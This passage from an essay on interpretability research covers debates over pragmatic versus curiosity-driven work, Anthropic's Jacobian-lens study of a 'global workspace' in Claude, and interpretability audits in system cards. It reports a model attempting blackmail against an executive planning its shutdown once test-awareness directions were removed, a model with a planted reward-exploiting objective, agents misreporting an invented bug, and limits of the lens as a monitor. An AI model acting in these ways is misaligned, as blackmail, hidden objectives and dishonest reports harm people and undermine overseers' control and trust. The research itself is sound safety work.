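The two results aren't directly comparable, because Gao's group trained new models with very few connections to make them easier to understand, whereas the older circuit came from an existing model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the method can be extended to existing models. He also says that neurons picked at random from his models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his group chose to isolate. His next goal is a model as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, that people can understand.

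In the comments, one critic argued that answering even a single question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure in the rest of the network. If Gao would accept less than certainty, the critic didn't see why his programme should count as ambitious rather than pragmatic. This objection is hard to dismiss because ARC failed to explain a network with 432 weights.

Gao and Google DeepMind's team both want measurements that can show a researcher to be wrong, but they disagree about what to measure. The team wants evidence that isn't stated purely in interpretability's own terms, such as a change in how often a model attempts blackmail. Gao is willing to improve measures of understanding first and expects the uses to follow. His measures are much better specifications than reconstruction error because each tests whether an explanation is correct, but they don't show which explanations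 anyone needs.

### The case for curiosity

Another objection came from a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whom others address as Richard. He doubted that the most important breakthroughs ever come with a plan for their impact. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

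The team had anticipated this and conceded that it might be true. It argued that the field has too much curiosity-driven research because researchers enjoy it, so the next person to join should probably be more pragmatic. The claim that there is too much is based on the team's impression of its colleagues, not a count. Newton and Darwin are also weak evidence, since both are famous successes.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, argues in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) that interpretability researchers should use their tools to ask what thinking is. He compares this to Galileo's use of the telescope. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope from Venetian glass that showed ships long before anyone could see them unaided, and the city's senators doubled his salary. Galileo then aimed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found moons around Jupiter.

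A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long struggled with the great scientific questions of his day, and Bau agreed and revised the passage. The corrected story is a better guide. Galileo had a tool that others had developed for practical purposes, and he knew of an important question it might help answer, whether the Earth moves around the Sun.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes an approach between the two positions. As Google DeepMind's team describes it, Lindsey's group starts from an interesting question, tries everything until it understands what is happening, then looks for an objective test. The steering work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model were steered towards believing it was in real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a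 direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent its usual persona. They asked only afterwards whether fixing the activity along that direction at a high value would make the model harder to manipulate.

Lindsey told the team that objective tasks are useful at the end but not much help along the way. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows why he is wary of them. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not produce any blackmail, so the researchers had to explore further. If they had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, the result would have been meaningless.

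Google DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's approach works partly because his group is among the first to examine each new model and has very good judgement about what to pursue. It advises most other researchers to limit undirected exploration to about two weeks and then look for a proxy task.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that under this advice, researchers who look inside models would have to beat those who only test outputs at the same tasks, despite needing more resources. The work that survived would be whatever improved scores, which may not be what increased understanding. This worry is reasonable, and Krakauer's group had a similar one about convenient techniques in neuroscience. It applies less to proxy tasks that require understanding. To find a hidden objective, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone, researchers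 have to get the explanation at least partly right.

### A question from neuroscience

A major interpretability result of 2026 came from question-first research. Neuroscientists distinguish the small part of brain activity that people can describe and reason with from the much larger part that runs automatically. Global workspace theory explains the difference by proposing that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many brain systems can read. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers started from the fact that people can usually put conscious thoughts into words, asked whether a language model has representations with the same property, and built a tool to find them.

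The tool is the Jacobian lens. Let *h* be the activity at some layer. The researchers measure how a tiny change in *h* would alter the model's final layer, at that point in the text and at later points, and average the answer over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix *J* for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens then calculates

*scores = W · J · h*,

where *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activity into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and so works poorly in early layers.

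Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested these directions mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked it to think of a sport, "soccer" was high on the list before it answered. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". The model normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6.

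They also split the model's representation of each concept in two. The part made of lens directions accounted for 6–7% of the representation's variance, yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest. Removing the strongest lens directions left the model fluent, but its accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning fell to near zero.

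The lens gave the researchers another way to examine the model's awareness of tests. They put Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 after they removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The confound that Google DeepMind's team raised about the earlier vector applies here too, because a direction for "fake" or "sham" may relate to honesty as well as to tests.

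Gurnee's group also tried the lens on the model with the planted objective, which was to exploit biases in the system that rated its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top words even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared for an ordinary model. The logit lens showed neither word. But the group knew which words to look for, and most of the other top words were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat". An investigator who didn't know the planted objective might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

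The best evidence that the group understood something is a training method that it derived from its account. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change its behaviour when it isn't asked. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on answers to questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They tested it, without such questions, on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and now had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. An AI model did the grading and the test set is small, but the prediction could easily have failed.

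Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the lens. It can name only concepts that the model's vocabulary covers with a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows little in the first third of the model's layers, and some of its lists make no sense. They also warn that a misaligned behaviour practised often enough might become automatic and never show up in the lens, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

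The group used features from SAEs, an older tool, to check whether lens directions have unusually strong effects on later layers. In some layers, the SAE features that best matched the lens directions had stronger effects than the directions themselves, which suggests that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately.

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of the theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report changed partly in response to their queries. Their scrutiny was useful, although they have a stake in the theory. Anthropic also released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on Claude because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private.

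### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic also uses interpretability when it checks models before release. The Sonnet 4.5 system card's section on the model's internals is 26 pages long, the longest in the card by the count in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*. In that section, Anthropic recommends that such audits become standard for the most advanced AI systems.

SAEs were still part of this work in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability* describes the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, including an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers estimated which features had influenced the model's behaviour instead of relying on the labels alone, which partly avoids ENCODE's mistake of treating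 activity as function. SAEs also suit audits, because auditors don't know in advance what they are looking for.
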